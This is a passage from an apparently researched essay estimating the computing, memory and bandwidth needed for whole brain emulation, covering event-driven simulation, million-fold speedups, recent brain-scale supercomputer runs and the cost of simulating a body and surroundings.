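Suppose a spike leaves 40% of the supply, the time constant is half a second, and the next spike arrives a second later. The formula shows that the supply has recovered to 92% by then. A clock-driven program makes 10,000 updates to reach nearly the same number.

The synapse in the post has three quantities that follow curves like this. Calculating all three takes about 75 operations, and handling the new spike and looking up its destination takes another 20 or so. At 100 operations per spike and one spike a second, a synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction. If the average neuron fires three times a second, the reduction is about 270-fold.

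For the whole brain the saving is much smaller:

| Component | Clock-driven FLOP/s | Event-driven FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Neurons | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The total falls by only a factor of 44, because the neurons need as much arithmetic as before. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron's voltage depends on ion channels whose opening depends on the voltage, and no simple formula gives its value a second later, so the program has to calculate the voltage step by step even when no spikes arrive. Neurons accounted for 2% of the original arithmetic and now account for about 95%. Even if synapses needed no arithmetic, the total couldn't fall below 3 × 10¹⁷.

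That floor depends heavily on the neuron model. With 200 compartments per neuron instead of five, it would rise to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, nearly as much as the clock-driven total, and skipping idle synapses would save only about half of the arithmetic. With integrate-and-fire neurons, which have a simple formula between spikes, the floor would fall almost to zero. The amount of detail in each neuron therefore largely determines how much computing the event-driven version needs, although it hardly affected the clock-driven version.

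Real hardware also reduces the saving. When a neuron fires, the program has to update about 2,000 synapses, possibly scattered across memory, and graphics processors handle scattered data inefficiently. The post cites benchmarks in which the penalty was about threefold. Sending spikes between thousands of processors would reduce the saving further, but nobody has published a measurement at the relevant scale. The post therefore assumes that the whole simulation would need 10 to 50 times less computing than the clock-driven version.

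Zanichelli and colleagues also expect savings of a few orders of magnitude for a whole brain. They caution that keeping track of events can cancel the gains in large, densely connected networks where many neurons fire at once.

### What learning adds

An emulation without long-term plasticity would be of limited use because it couldn't form memories and would have trouble following a conversation. To include plasticity, the post doubles the clock-driven arithmetic to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and the memory to about 5 petabytes. Most of the extra memory holds traces of recent activity, which determine whether the learning rules strengthen or weaken a synapse.

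Some kinds of learning take little computing to simulate. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. The program has to update a synapse only when one of its neurons fires, so at 100 operations per update this takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Slower processes, such as the growth of new synapses, need an update at most once a second.

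In other models, learning depends on the calcium concentration at each synapse, which changes continuously. The post suggests updating it 100 times a second. If each update takes eight operations, the updates need 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, almost half as much as the neurons. At 1,000 updates a second, which may be necessary to follow calcium's fast rise, they need 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the rest of the event-driven simulation.

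The effect on memory traffic is more serious. Reading and rewriting one 4-byte calcium value for every synapse 100 times a second takes 136 petabytes per second. The post estimates that its event-driven emulation needs only 10 to 15 petabytes per second and concludes that bandwidth is no longer a constraint. This is true only if the program can calculate calcium between spikes with a formula, as it does for the synapse's other quantities.

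The post's last saving is to use 2-byte numbers where possible, which reduces the memory to about 3.5 petabytes, or perhaps 4.5 if the learning traces need full precision. The post also halves the arithmetic, bringing the central estimate to about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the number of operations actually stays the same, and each H100 does twice as many per second. The post also uses this higher speed, so it counts the saving twice. With this corrected, the arithmetic needs about 9,000 H100s instead of 5,000. However, 6 × 10¹⁷ is still a reasonable central figure, because the event-driven table gives 3.2 × 10¹⁷ before any allowance for learning or overheads.

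The machine needs about 44,000 H100s just to hold 3.5 petabytes, so a real-time emulation would leave most of the processors' arithmetic circuits idle. At $2 per processor per hour, the machine would cost nearly $90,000 an hour.

The post's central case halves this by deleting weak synapses until the data fits in about 2 petabytes. According to the post, nobody has tested such pruning in a detailed brain simulation. There is some reason to doubt that it would work, because Bartol and colleagues found that small spines matched as closely as large ones, which suggests that the brain sets weak synapses as carefully as strong ones.

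### A million times faster

None of these papers gives the requirements for a million-fold speedup. The figures below come from simple arithmetic on their estimates, and the last column assumes that each H100 performs 130 trillion operations a second.

| Estimate | FLOP/s at normal speed | FLOP/s at a million times | H100s for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ | 8 million |
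| Event-driven, with learning | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²³ | 5 billion |
| Clock-driven, without long-term learning | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 110 billion |
| Roadmap, electrophysiology | 10²² | 10²⁸ | 77 trillion |

A forecast quoted in the LessWrong post puts the world's stock of AI processors at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. Supplying the computing in Carlsmith's figure would take a fifth of that stock, but the event-driven emulation would need more than a hundred times the entire stock.

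The stored data hardly grows, so the compute-to-storage ratio rises with the speed. For the event-driven emulation it is

6 × 10²³ FLOP/s ÷ 3.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per byte

For an H100 it is

1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes ≈ 1,600 FLOP/s per byte

An emulation running a million times faster than a living brain therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much arithmetic per stored byte as an H100 provides. Five billion H100s could do the arithmetic, but they would have about 100,000 times as much memory as the emulation needs. Each would hold about 760 kilobytes of the emulation's data, enough for around 19 neurons and their synapses.

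The emulation also needs far more memory traffic per stored byte than an H100 can provide. Each spike that reaches a synapse makes the program read a 32-byte record and write it back, which moves 64 bytes. At one spike a second, 170 trillion synapses produce about 11 petabytes of traffic per second, or 1.1 × 10²² bytes per second at a million times normal speed. The machine stores 3.5 petabytes, so it moves the equivalent of its entire store about three million times a second. An H100 can read its whole memory only about 37 times a second, which is lower by a factor of roughly 80,000.

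The neurons' compartments add to the synapses' memory traffic. If each of a neuron's five compartments has four 2-byte values that change at every step, reading and writing them all adds about 70 petabytes per second at normal speed, unless the values stay in cache. In a machine with only 19 neurons per processor, both these values and the synapses would easily fit in cache, which could solve the bandwidth problem.

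The machine would still be too slow to finish each step in time, as it was for the ten-neuron network. A step that simulates 0.1 milliseconds has to finish in a tenth of a nanosecond, about a fifth of one tick of an H100's clock, so no number of H100s could run the emulation at this speed.

The ratio of 100,000 isn't sensitive to most of the details. Correcting the double-counted saving from 2-byte numbers doubles it, pruning to 2 petabytes nearly doubles it, and using 4.5 petabytes reduces it by about a fifth. The choice of method matters much more. Carlsmith's 10²¹ FLOP/s and a 2.1-petabyte description give about 480,000 FLOP/s per byte, only 300 times what an H100 provides. The roadmap's electrophysiology figure would require billions of times what an H100 provides if the storage stayed the same.

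Computers' ratio of arithmetic speed to memory has been rising. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, which had 41 trillion FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004, with the American supercomputer El Capitan, which had 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes in 2024. The ratio rose from about 4 FLOP/s per byte to about 320. This trend worsens the memory bottleneck in ordinary brain simulations, but it would help a very fast emulation, which needs extra arithmetic far more than extra memory. Growth in bandwidth would help less, because bandwidth has grown by about 1.6 times every two years, compared with 3 times for arithmetic.

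In the scenarios of Sandberg's model where computing power arrives last, the computing to run the first emulation at normal speed costs between $1 million and $1 billion. Running it a million times faster would cost between $1 trillion and $1 quadrillion, if cost were the only obstacle. In some of his other scenarios, computing is so cheap by the time scanning and neuroscience are ready that $1 million buys billions of emulations. Fast emulations would then be affordable, up to whatever speed the brain's step-by-step dynamics allow. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take those scenarios.

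### How slowly can an emulation run?

The economist Robin Hanson considered the same ratio while finishing *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulated people, because he wanted to know how slowly the slowest of them would run. He asked AI Impacts for estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity. Grace (2015) explains his reasoning in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*.

An emulation running at half speed needs half as much computing power but the same amount of memory. If C is the hourly cost of the computing at normal speed, M is the hourly cost of the memory, and s is the speedup factor, the total cost per hour is

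sC + M

Halving the speed nearly halves the total cost while sC is much larger than M, but slowing down further saves little once sC falls below M. Hanson therefore expected the slowest emulations to run at about s = M/C, where the two costs are equal. His estimates of that speed ranged from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, with a middle value of a ten-billionth.

At the middle speed, an emulation that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced a little over a year. (Grace gives a thousand years for the fastest case, but a millionth of the universe's age is nearly 14,000 years.)

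The event-driven estimate puts the crossover much higher. The 44,000 H100s that hold 3.5 petabytes can do about ten times as much arithmetic as a real-time emulation needs. If the whole brain has to stay in the H100s' memory, storage therefore determines how many are needed up to about ten times normal speed. The LessWrong post estimates a limit of about five times normal speed. In its central case of 20,000 H100s, each one takes 11 microseconds per step to update its share of the neurons. At five times normal speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times, it must finish within 10 microseconds, which is less than the update alone takes.

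A slow emulation could use cheaper storage. The post's prices are $2 an hour for an H100 and $20 a month for a terabyte of ordinary cloud storage. At those rates, 3.5 petabytes cost about $96 an hour, and the arithmetic at human speed costs about $9,200 an hour. The two costs would be equal at about a hundredth of human speed. If the arithmetic required the roadmap's 10²² FLOP/s, they would be equal slightly below a millionth of human speed, near the top of Hanson's range. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, they would be equal below a billionth.

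Hanson's calculation compares only prices, but cheap storage is also slow to read. About 117 hard disks of 30 terabytes each could hold the event-driven emulation. If neurons fire once a second on average, the disks must look up the synapses of 86 billion firing neurons for each second the emulated person experiences. At 10 milliseconds per search, with all the disks working at once, that takes about 85 days. The emulation would therefore run at roughly one seven-millionth of human speed, and cheaper arithmetic would not make it faster.

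## Supercomputer runs: how fast brain-sized simulations go

Research groups have already simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Their timings provide a check on the estimates above, which assume that processors can do arithmetic at close to their advertised speed. No group has reported a run of this size that keeps up with a living brain.

### Three large runs

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs) in China. The neurons are integrate-and-fire units with no branches, and the simulation advances in one-millisecond steps. Its large-scale layout comes from MRI scans of co-author Jianfeng Feng. The scans divide his brain into voxels, cubes three millimetres wide, and are used to set the probability that a neuron in one voxel connects to a neuron in another. The program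 picks individual connections at random according to these probabilities, so the network reproduces Feng's general anatomy but not his memories.

One second of simulated activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. At firing rates typical of the cortex, 1/65 of real time is therefore a fairer figure for the speed than 1/120. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives roughly 1/120, which applies only to the highest firing rate. Extrapolating the trend suggests that the simulation would still take about 50 seconds if no neuron fired, because the program has to update every neuron at every step.

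Neuroscientists also want faster simulations. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the published version of this work, Wang and Aimone (2024) point out that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months. At 65 seconds per simulated second, simulating a month of brain activity would take more than five years.

The second run has far fewer neurons but simulates each in much more detail. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex that it built with the Allen Institute in Seattle and ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model has more than 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. According to GeekWire, each neuron is modeled as a tree of hundreds of connected compartments, and simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds.

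*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the three, a simulation of 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (individual computers) of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The paper reports computing times of about 2,900 seconds but not how much brain time they covered, so the simulation's speed relative to a living brain is unknown.

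| | *Digital Twin Brain* | Mouse cortex | *CerebroSim* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 9 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion | 100 trillion |
| Compartments per neuron | 1 | Hundreds | 1 |
| Hardware | 14,012 GPUs | 145,728 nodes | 18,432 nodes |
| Computing time per simulated second | 65 to 119 seconds | Up to 32 seconds | Not reported |
| Share of peak arithmetic speed | Under 2% | Under 2% | 1.1% |

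The first simulation would have to run at least 65 million times faster to reach a million times the speed of a living brain, and the mouse cortex simulation up to 32 million times faster.

The mouse run also gives an independent estimate of how much arithmetic detailed neurons need. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the run, which took 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain time. That comes to about 26 billion operations per neuron per simulated second. If all 86 billion human neurons needed as much, a real-time emulation would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex needed as much, it would take 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Both figures are closer to the 10²² in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap than to the event-driven estimate of 6 × 10¹⁷, which assumes only five compartments per neuron.

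Earlier large runs were mostly slower. Lu and colleagues list one on Japan's K computer with 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, which took 322 seconds per simulated second in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Another, with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, took 388 seconds. The only runs they list that were faster than real time are models of the cerebellum, including one with a billion neurons that took 0.78 seconds per simulated second. The cerebellum has a regular, repeating structure and relatively few synapses per neuron, which probably keeps most communication local.

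### Why most of the arithmetic circuits sit idle

Each LineShine node can do up to 120.6 trillion operations a second, so 18,432 of them have a combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained 2.444 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 1% of that peak. Some of the peak probably comes from matrix-multiplication circuits, which spiking networks can hardly use, but those circuits are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

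The figures for the GPU run are similar. Each GPU had a peak speed of 9 trillion operations a second, but reached only about 0.15 trillion in its most productive phase and 2 to 5 billion while adding up incoming spikes. Each GPU held an average of 6.1 million neurons. Even if every neuron needed a thousand operations per step, the arithmetic would take 0.7 milliseconds at peak speed, but the steps actually took 65 milliseconds.

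**Scattered memory reads** cause some of the lost time. Feng and colleagues store each sending neuron's synapses side by side, but the target neurons are spread across memory. Updating a target takes only a few operations, and the processor often spends much longer waiting for the data than doing the arithmetic.

CerebroSim ran a little faster when it loaded the next synapse while still working on the current one. Loading synapses further ahead was slower than loading just the next one, because few of them were active and the processor fetched the rest unnecessarily.

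Several processor cores may also update the same neuron at once, and one addition can then overwrite another. Programmers usually prevent this by making the cores take turns, which takes time. CerebroSim instead gives each thread, or stream of instructions, its own set of neurons. Every thread reads all the incoming spikes and skips synapses onto neurons that belong to other threads. This duplicates some reading, but the threads don't have to wait for each other.

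**Small messages** waste much of the network's capacity. CerebroSim runs 16 processes on each node, nearly 295,000 in all, and each process sends its spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message is only 357 bytes long, while network links typically need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. If the efficient size were 8,000 bytes, messages this short would use about 4.4% of a link's bandwidth.

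The program therefore combines messages heading in the same direction and passes them through intermediate processes, which sort and forward them. Spikes in the model also take an average of about 76 steps to travel along axons, so the program can send most of them well before the receiving neurons need them. With these changes, the whole program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication routines, which deliver every spike to every process.

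**Synchronisation** makes fast processors wait for slow ones. In the GPU run, no processor can finish a step until it has received spikes from the others, so each step takes as long as the slowest processor needs. Real anatomy makes the delay worse, because some voxels have up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as others.

Uneven traffic can also jam the network. If eight GPUs send data to a ninth at the same moment, and the total exceeds what the ninth's link can carry, all eight transfers are delayed. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives this example. The group, some of whom also worked on the GPU run, found that balancing traffic between links reduced delays more than minimising total traffic did. Their method puts strongly connected neurons on the same GPU, then sorts the GPUs into groups and sends messages between groups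 through "bridge" GPUs.

A simulation can run fast simply because its wiring is unrealistic. Lu and colleagues tested how much the brain's layout affects speed by building an artificial network in which each voxel connects to only two neighbours. With the same number of neurons and synapses per neuron, it ran much faster than the version based on brain scans, where a voxel in the cortex connects to 170 others on average.

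### Adding nodes to a network of fixed size

Extra nodes can make a simulation larger or faster. In a weak-scaling test, the network grows along with the machine. When Feng and colleagues went from 144 to 18,432 nodes and enlarged the network to match, the computing time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. They report 91% efficiency for the main simulation, including communication. This result shows that the program can handle a very large network, but the extra nodes did not make the simulation faster.

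Strong-scaling tests keep the network the same size as nodes are added. The next table gives the results for a whole brain, half a brain and a quarter of a brain. The last column is the increase in nodes multiplied by the efficiency.

| Network | Nodes | Increase in nodes | Efficiency | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter brain | 576 to 9,216 | 16 times | 90% | 14.4 times |
| Half brain | 2,304 to 9,216 | 4 times | 93% | 3.7 times |
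| Half brain | 2,304 to 18,432 | 8 times | 71% | 5.7 times |
| Whole brain | 4,608 to 18,432 | 4 times | 94% | 3.8 times |

For the half-brain network, the last doubling, from 9,216 to 18,432 nodes, increased the speed by a factor of only about 1.5. According to the paper, this was because the nodes could no longer do all their communication while computing.

For example, suppose a node needs 10 milliseconds to compute a step and 6 milliseconds to exchange messages. If it does both at once, the step takes 10 milliseconds and the messages add no time. With twice as many nodes, each has half as many neurons and computes its step in 5 milliseconds, but the messages still take about 6, so the step takes 6 milliseconds instead of 5. After another doubling, the computing takes 2.5 milliseconds and the step still takes 6. Adding more nodes doesn't shorten the step any further, and may lengthen it,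 because the same spikes have to reach more nodes in smaller messages.

The 94% for the whole brain looks better, but it covers only a fourfold increase in nodes. At 18,432 nodes, each one still had 4.7 million neurons to keep it busy. The half-brain network fell to 71% when each node had 2.3 million, so a whole brain would probably run into the same trouble on a machine twice as large. The number of nodes seems to matter as well. The quarter-brain network also had 2.3 million neurons per node at its largest size, yet its efficiency was 90% on half as many nodes. (The comparison is rough, because each network's efficiency is relative to a different starting point.)

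The mouse simulation already divided the work into little more than one neuron per core. It ran on 145,728 Fugaku nodes, each with 48 cores for computing and about 62 neurons to simulate. Even so, it was up to 32 times slower than a living brain. Dividing the work much further would require splitting single neurons between cores, which would then have to exchange voltages at every step.

### Why a 20,000-GPU emulation stalls near five times real time

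The post on the AI transition limits its emulation on 20,000 H100s to about five times normal speed because of the time each processor needs to update its neurons. Each H100 has 4.3 million of them, and each neuron needs about 345 operations per step of 0.1 milliseconds:

4.3 million × 345 ÷ 130 trillion per second ≈ 11 microseconds

At five times real time, each step lasts 20 microseconds, of which 9 are available for spikes and messages. At ten times real time, no time is left for them.

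With 200,000 H100s, the arithmetic would take only about 1 microsecond. The post limits the cluster to 20,000 because that is enough to hold the data, and adding more would make each emulation more expensive. The five-fold limit therefore applies to a cluster of that size, and someone willing to pay more could probably exceed it.

Network delays limit how fast a simulation can run, and adding processors can't remove that limit. At 100 times the speed of a living brain, each simulation step has to finish within 1 microsecond, which is about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, according to the post. Feng and colleagues report a delay of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine. If processors must exchange messages after every step, simulations on present networks can't reach even that speed.

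The travel time of spikes could loosen this limit. If every spike between processors took at least a millisecond to arrive, the processors could compute ten steps between exchanges, and a hop of 1.07 microseconds would allow a speedup of just over 900. But some connections in CerebroSim have delays of a single step. An emulation would have to keep neurons joined by such fast connections on the same processor, and nobody has shown that a human brain can be divided up that way. Even then, the speedup would be only about a thousandth of the million-fold target.

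The 20,000 H100s may also fall short of five times real time, because the figure of 11 microseconds assumes that each processor runs at its full advertised speed. At 2% of that speed, the neuron updates would take about 570 microseconds per step, and the emulation would run nearly six times slower than real time. The 2% figure may be too pessimistic, since neurons with several compartments need more arithmetic for each number the processor reads than integrate-and-fire neurons do. But the mouse model's neurons have hundreds of compartments, and that run also used under 2% of the machine's speed.

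Memory traffic also limits speed, and the post's limit doesn't account for all of it. Under the assumptions used earlier, the changing values in the neurons' compartments produce about 70 petabytes of traffic per second at normal speed. Each of the 20,000 H100s would have to handle about 3.4 terabytes per second, but its memory can supply only about 3. The emulation would therefore run slightly slower than real time unless it reused data in the cache. If spike delays let the program advance each neuron ten steps at a time, the traffic would fall tenfold and the memory could support about eight times real time. So five times real time looks possible on this cluster, but only with software much more efficient than any of the three runs used.

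### Generating synapses instead of storing them

CerebroSim can save memory by regenerating synapses each time they are needed instead of storing them. It uses a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. When a neuron fires, the program calculates a seed from the neuron's number and some other identifiers, and uses it to generate a list of the neuron's targets with the strength and delay of each connection. It delivers the spike and discards the list. The next time the neuron fires, the same calculation produces the same list.

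Feng and colleagues tested this on 144 nodes with 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index reduced memory use to 65.0% of the baseline, and generating the synapses reduced it to 21.8%. They report that the extra calculation barely affected running time, which makes sense because the machine's arithmetic circuits are mostly idle.

Like the earlier programs that regenerate their connections, CerebroSim can't reproduce a particular person's wiring this way, because a seed is far too short to specify it. Suppose the seed has 64 bits. The generator can then produce at most 2⁶⁴ different networks. At 5 bits each, the strengths of a person's 170 trillion synapses take up 8.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, so there are

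2^(8.5 × 10¹⁴)

possible sets of strengths. Almost none of them have a 64-bit seed that would produce them. A generator that could produce any of these sets would need a seed of 8.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 0.11 petabytes, which is exactly as much space as the strengths themselves take up. The targets add to this for the same reason.

If the strengths or the wiring follow a pattern, a program could use it to shorten the description. For example, a rule might predict roughly how many connections run between two regions. But two people whose brains follow the same rules still have different memories, and the program would have to store whatever makes them different.

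Learning causes another problem. CerebroSim can discard its synapses and regenerate them because they never change. If learning changed a synapse's strength, the generator would still produce the old value, so the program would have to store the new one. It could store only the changes, but in a copy of an adult's brain, nearly every synapse may already differ from what a generator would produce.

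Even for a generic network, this method would be much less useful at a million times the speed of a living brain, because the machine would have far more memory than it needed and too little capacity for arithmetic.

### Size without biology

Many neuroscientists doubt that having as many neurons as a brain makes a network much like one. Both human-scale runs use integrate-and-fire neurons, which lack working dendrites. None of the three models learns, and none includes neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond depending on what the animal is doing. The mouse model's neurons have realistic branches, but *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, a news summary, reports that the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input.

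The evidence that the human-scale models behave like brains is also thin. Lu and colleagues checked their GPU program against a version on ordinary processors, and the spike times matched exactly. This shows that the program solves its equations correctly, but not that the equations are right for a brain. The team also adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled brain scans, and reported a correlation of over 0.65 during a visual task. But they fitted the settings on a smaller model with 0.2 billion neurons, and each setting applied to a whole population of neurons, so a good match reveals little about individual neurons. Wang and Aimone call the work an important milestone but say that such experiments show the brain only in "broad strokes".

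The CerebroSim paper shows spikes from 5,638 neurons in four voxels, under normal conditions and in a simulated epileptic state, where the activity looks more irregular. The paper describes these patterns in words and doesn't compare them with recordings from patients. It also acknowledges an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and brain scans. Simpler models that track the average activity of populations of neurons are already useful for studying how seizures start and spread, so it isn't clear what simulating 86 billion separate neurons adds.

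Even the smallest nervous systems are hard to reproduce. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades. According to the post on the AI transition, the best simulation of the worm as of 2026 reproduces basic movement but can't learn and doesn't copy any individual worm.

The builders claim less than an emulation would require. In GEN's *Brain simulation*, Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the mouse project, calls the run a technical milestone that "shows the door is open" to such simulations, given enough computing power. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the model as a way to test ideas about how seizures spread or how brain waves affect focus, which researchers could previously test only in real tissue, one experiment at a time. Feng and colleagues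 say they left out plasticity because there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. They expect better recordings and better models of blood flow to close the gap between simulations and scans. Lu and colleagues argue that their model at least uses the layout of a real brain and attempts a real task, while earlier networks of similar size did neither.

These answers are reasonable for a research tool, but they don't resolve the objection for emulation. Adding the missing biology would also slow the simulations. Wang and Aimone expect that learning and realistic branches will greatly increase the computing needed, and that neurons may eventually need more computing than synapses. As a rough estimate based on the mouse run, a human-sized network with equally detailed neurons would take between 4 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²¹ operations per simulated second. At the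 speed CerebroSim sustained on LineShine, one second of brain activity would take between five hours and a day to compute.

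## Embodied simulations: what a body and surroundings add

None of the three large simulations controls a body. A living brain sends commands to muscles, the muscles move the body, and the senses detect the result, which changes the next command. An emulation needs additional software, or a robot, to complete this loop.

### What the body sends back

When an animal walks, each swing of a leg stretches its muscles, and receptors in the muscles send signals that adjust the next step. Sandberg and Bostrom describe simulations of lampreys, stick insects and a cat's hind legs that include this kind of feedback, which helps the movements adapt to outside forces.

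Other signals are chemical. Breathing changes the gases dissolved in the blood, which also carries hormones, nutrients and salt to the brain. People usually notice these signals only when they cause a feeling such as hunger or thirst.

An emulation could probably run for a short time without a simulated body or surroundings. But people deprived of sensation or movement seem to develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days, and at a million times normal speed, three days pass in about a quarter of a second. A fast emulation might deteriorate before anyone noticed that its senses were faulty.

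The spinal cord is a special case, because it learns some of the control of movement itself. It has about 13.5 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the brain's total, so simulating it adds very little computing. If the scan leaves it out, a generic cord might do instead, but the emulated person could need months of rehabilitation with a nearly paralysed body. (At a million times normal speed, three months take about eight seconds.)

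### Worms and flies

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the worm *C. elegans*, simulates the whole loop between neurons, body and surroundings. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a simulated worm moving through a fluid in which the concentration of food varies from place to place. The concentration affects the neurons, which drive 96 muscles. The muscles bend a body made of 3,341 tetrahedra. The body pushes against the fluid, which moves the worm to a place with a different concentration.

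The model reproduces the worm's zigzag movement towards food. Deleting the synapses or the neurons' branches disrupts forward movement. The center says that the model covers all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count only 136 and list the full network as future work.

BAAIWorm's body doesn't take much computing because the program calculates thrust and drag at the worm's surface instead of simulating all the surrounding fluid. The body and its surroundings run in real time at 30 frames per second. OpenWorm, an older project, has more detailed physics, including a soft-tissue simulation based on fluid dynamics (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, *OpenWorm*, 2014). However, its signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so movement doesn't affect the neurons.

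A third worm model sends signals from the neurons to the body and back. Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, connected 279 neurons to muscles and a body, and included a procedure that changes the neural activity when an outside force acts on the body. They tested the model by applying such forces and by injecting current into neurons.

These models are still far from emulations of a worm. BAAIWorm has simplified senses and performs only one kind of movement. Its builders adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings, because nobody has measured most of those strengths. An article in Asterisk points out that a simulation based only on a fixed wiring diagram can't learn, so it won't behave much like the real animal for long.

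The models also do not copy an individual worm. The original wiring diagram of *C. elegans* combined data from five worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

NeuroMechFly simulates a fruit fly's body, including its jointed legs. The second version adds vision and smell, and the simulated fly can walk over rough ground, find the source of an odour and follow another fly. But engineers wrote or trained most of the controllers that produce these behaviours, so the simulation doesn't include a copy of a fly's brain.

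A 2026 experiment shows that a simulated body can walk realistically without an accurate emulation of its brain. Researchers connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a different model of a fly's body. They randomly assigned signals from 148 sensors on the body to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked much like a real one. All the learning took place in the trained network, and the researchers note that random wiring could have replaced the worm's. Tests of an emulation therefore need to check its internal activity and its responses to disturbances, as well as whether it moves realistically.

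### A human body and a room

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to simulate a human body and its surroundings at normal speed. They collected figures for the separate parts:

| Part | What the program simulates | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | 200 rigid bones with simple muscles | An ordinary workstation |
| Soft tissue | About 600 muscles that bulge and collide | About 10¹⁴ |
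| Sight | Realistic lighting at 30 frames per second | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Hearing | All the sound waves in a two-metre cube of air | Up to 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Brain | A network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |

The soft-tissue figure comes from a simulation of 30 arm muscles that took 240 seconds per frame on one processor running at a few billion operations a second. At 3 billion operations a second, 20 times as many muscles at 30 frames per second would need

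240 × 3 × 10⁹ × 20 × 30 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

so the roadmap's figure looks a few times too low. The figure for sight is probably too high, because it covers complete pictures. An eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze, and the program could draw the rest more coarsely. People also tolerate a surprising amount of error. They may overlook a 20% change in an object's length if they aren't paying attention to it, and a 3% change even if they are.

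Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the surroundings would take several hundred trillion operations a second. A generous round figure for the body and surroundings together is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is a thousandth of their estimate for a spiking brain and about a six-hundredth of the event-driven estimate of 6 × 10¹⁷. But it equals Carlsmith's central figure for matching the brain's performance, so if he is right, a convincing body and surroundings could double the total.

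Simulating a body and surroundings can take a lot of computing even if it is a small fraction of the total. At a million times normal speed, a simulation that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in real time would need 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 8 million H100s.

### When the body becomes expensive

The body's share of the computing is negligible with rigid limbs and still small with soft tissue. Chemistry can also take little computing if the program treats each region of the body as well mixed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that human metabolism involves 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules, and say that their concentrations mostly change no faster than once a second. A program that tracks 2,500 of them in 100 regions, using 1,000 operations per second for each molecule in each region, needs 250 million FLOP/s. Tracking the roughly 650,000 interactions between proteins in the same way would take 65 billion FLOP/s,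 which is still trivial.

Tracking the same 2,500 molecules separately in each cell is much harder. A body has roughly 30 trillion cells, so the requirement becomes

30 trillion × 2,500 × 1,000 ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

or over a hundred times the event-driven estimate for the brain. The body also has about 50 times the brain's volume. If a program divided it into pieces as small as those in the roadmap's metabolic model of the brain, and updated them as often, the body would need about 50 times as much computing as the brain.

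There is little reason to simulate the rest of the body cell by cell. A liver cell affects thought mainly through what it adds to the blood or removes from it, and a model of the whole liver can calculate that without simulating each cell. The body would add much to the computing needed only if the chemistry inside individual cells outside the brain turned out to matter.

### How much data the senses deliver

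Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre fires ten times a second on average, and the program uses 4 bytes to record which fibre fired and when, the two eyes deliver

2 million × 10 × 4 = 80 million bytes per second

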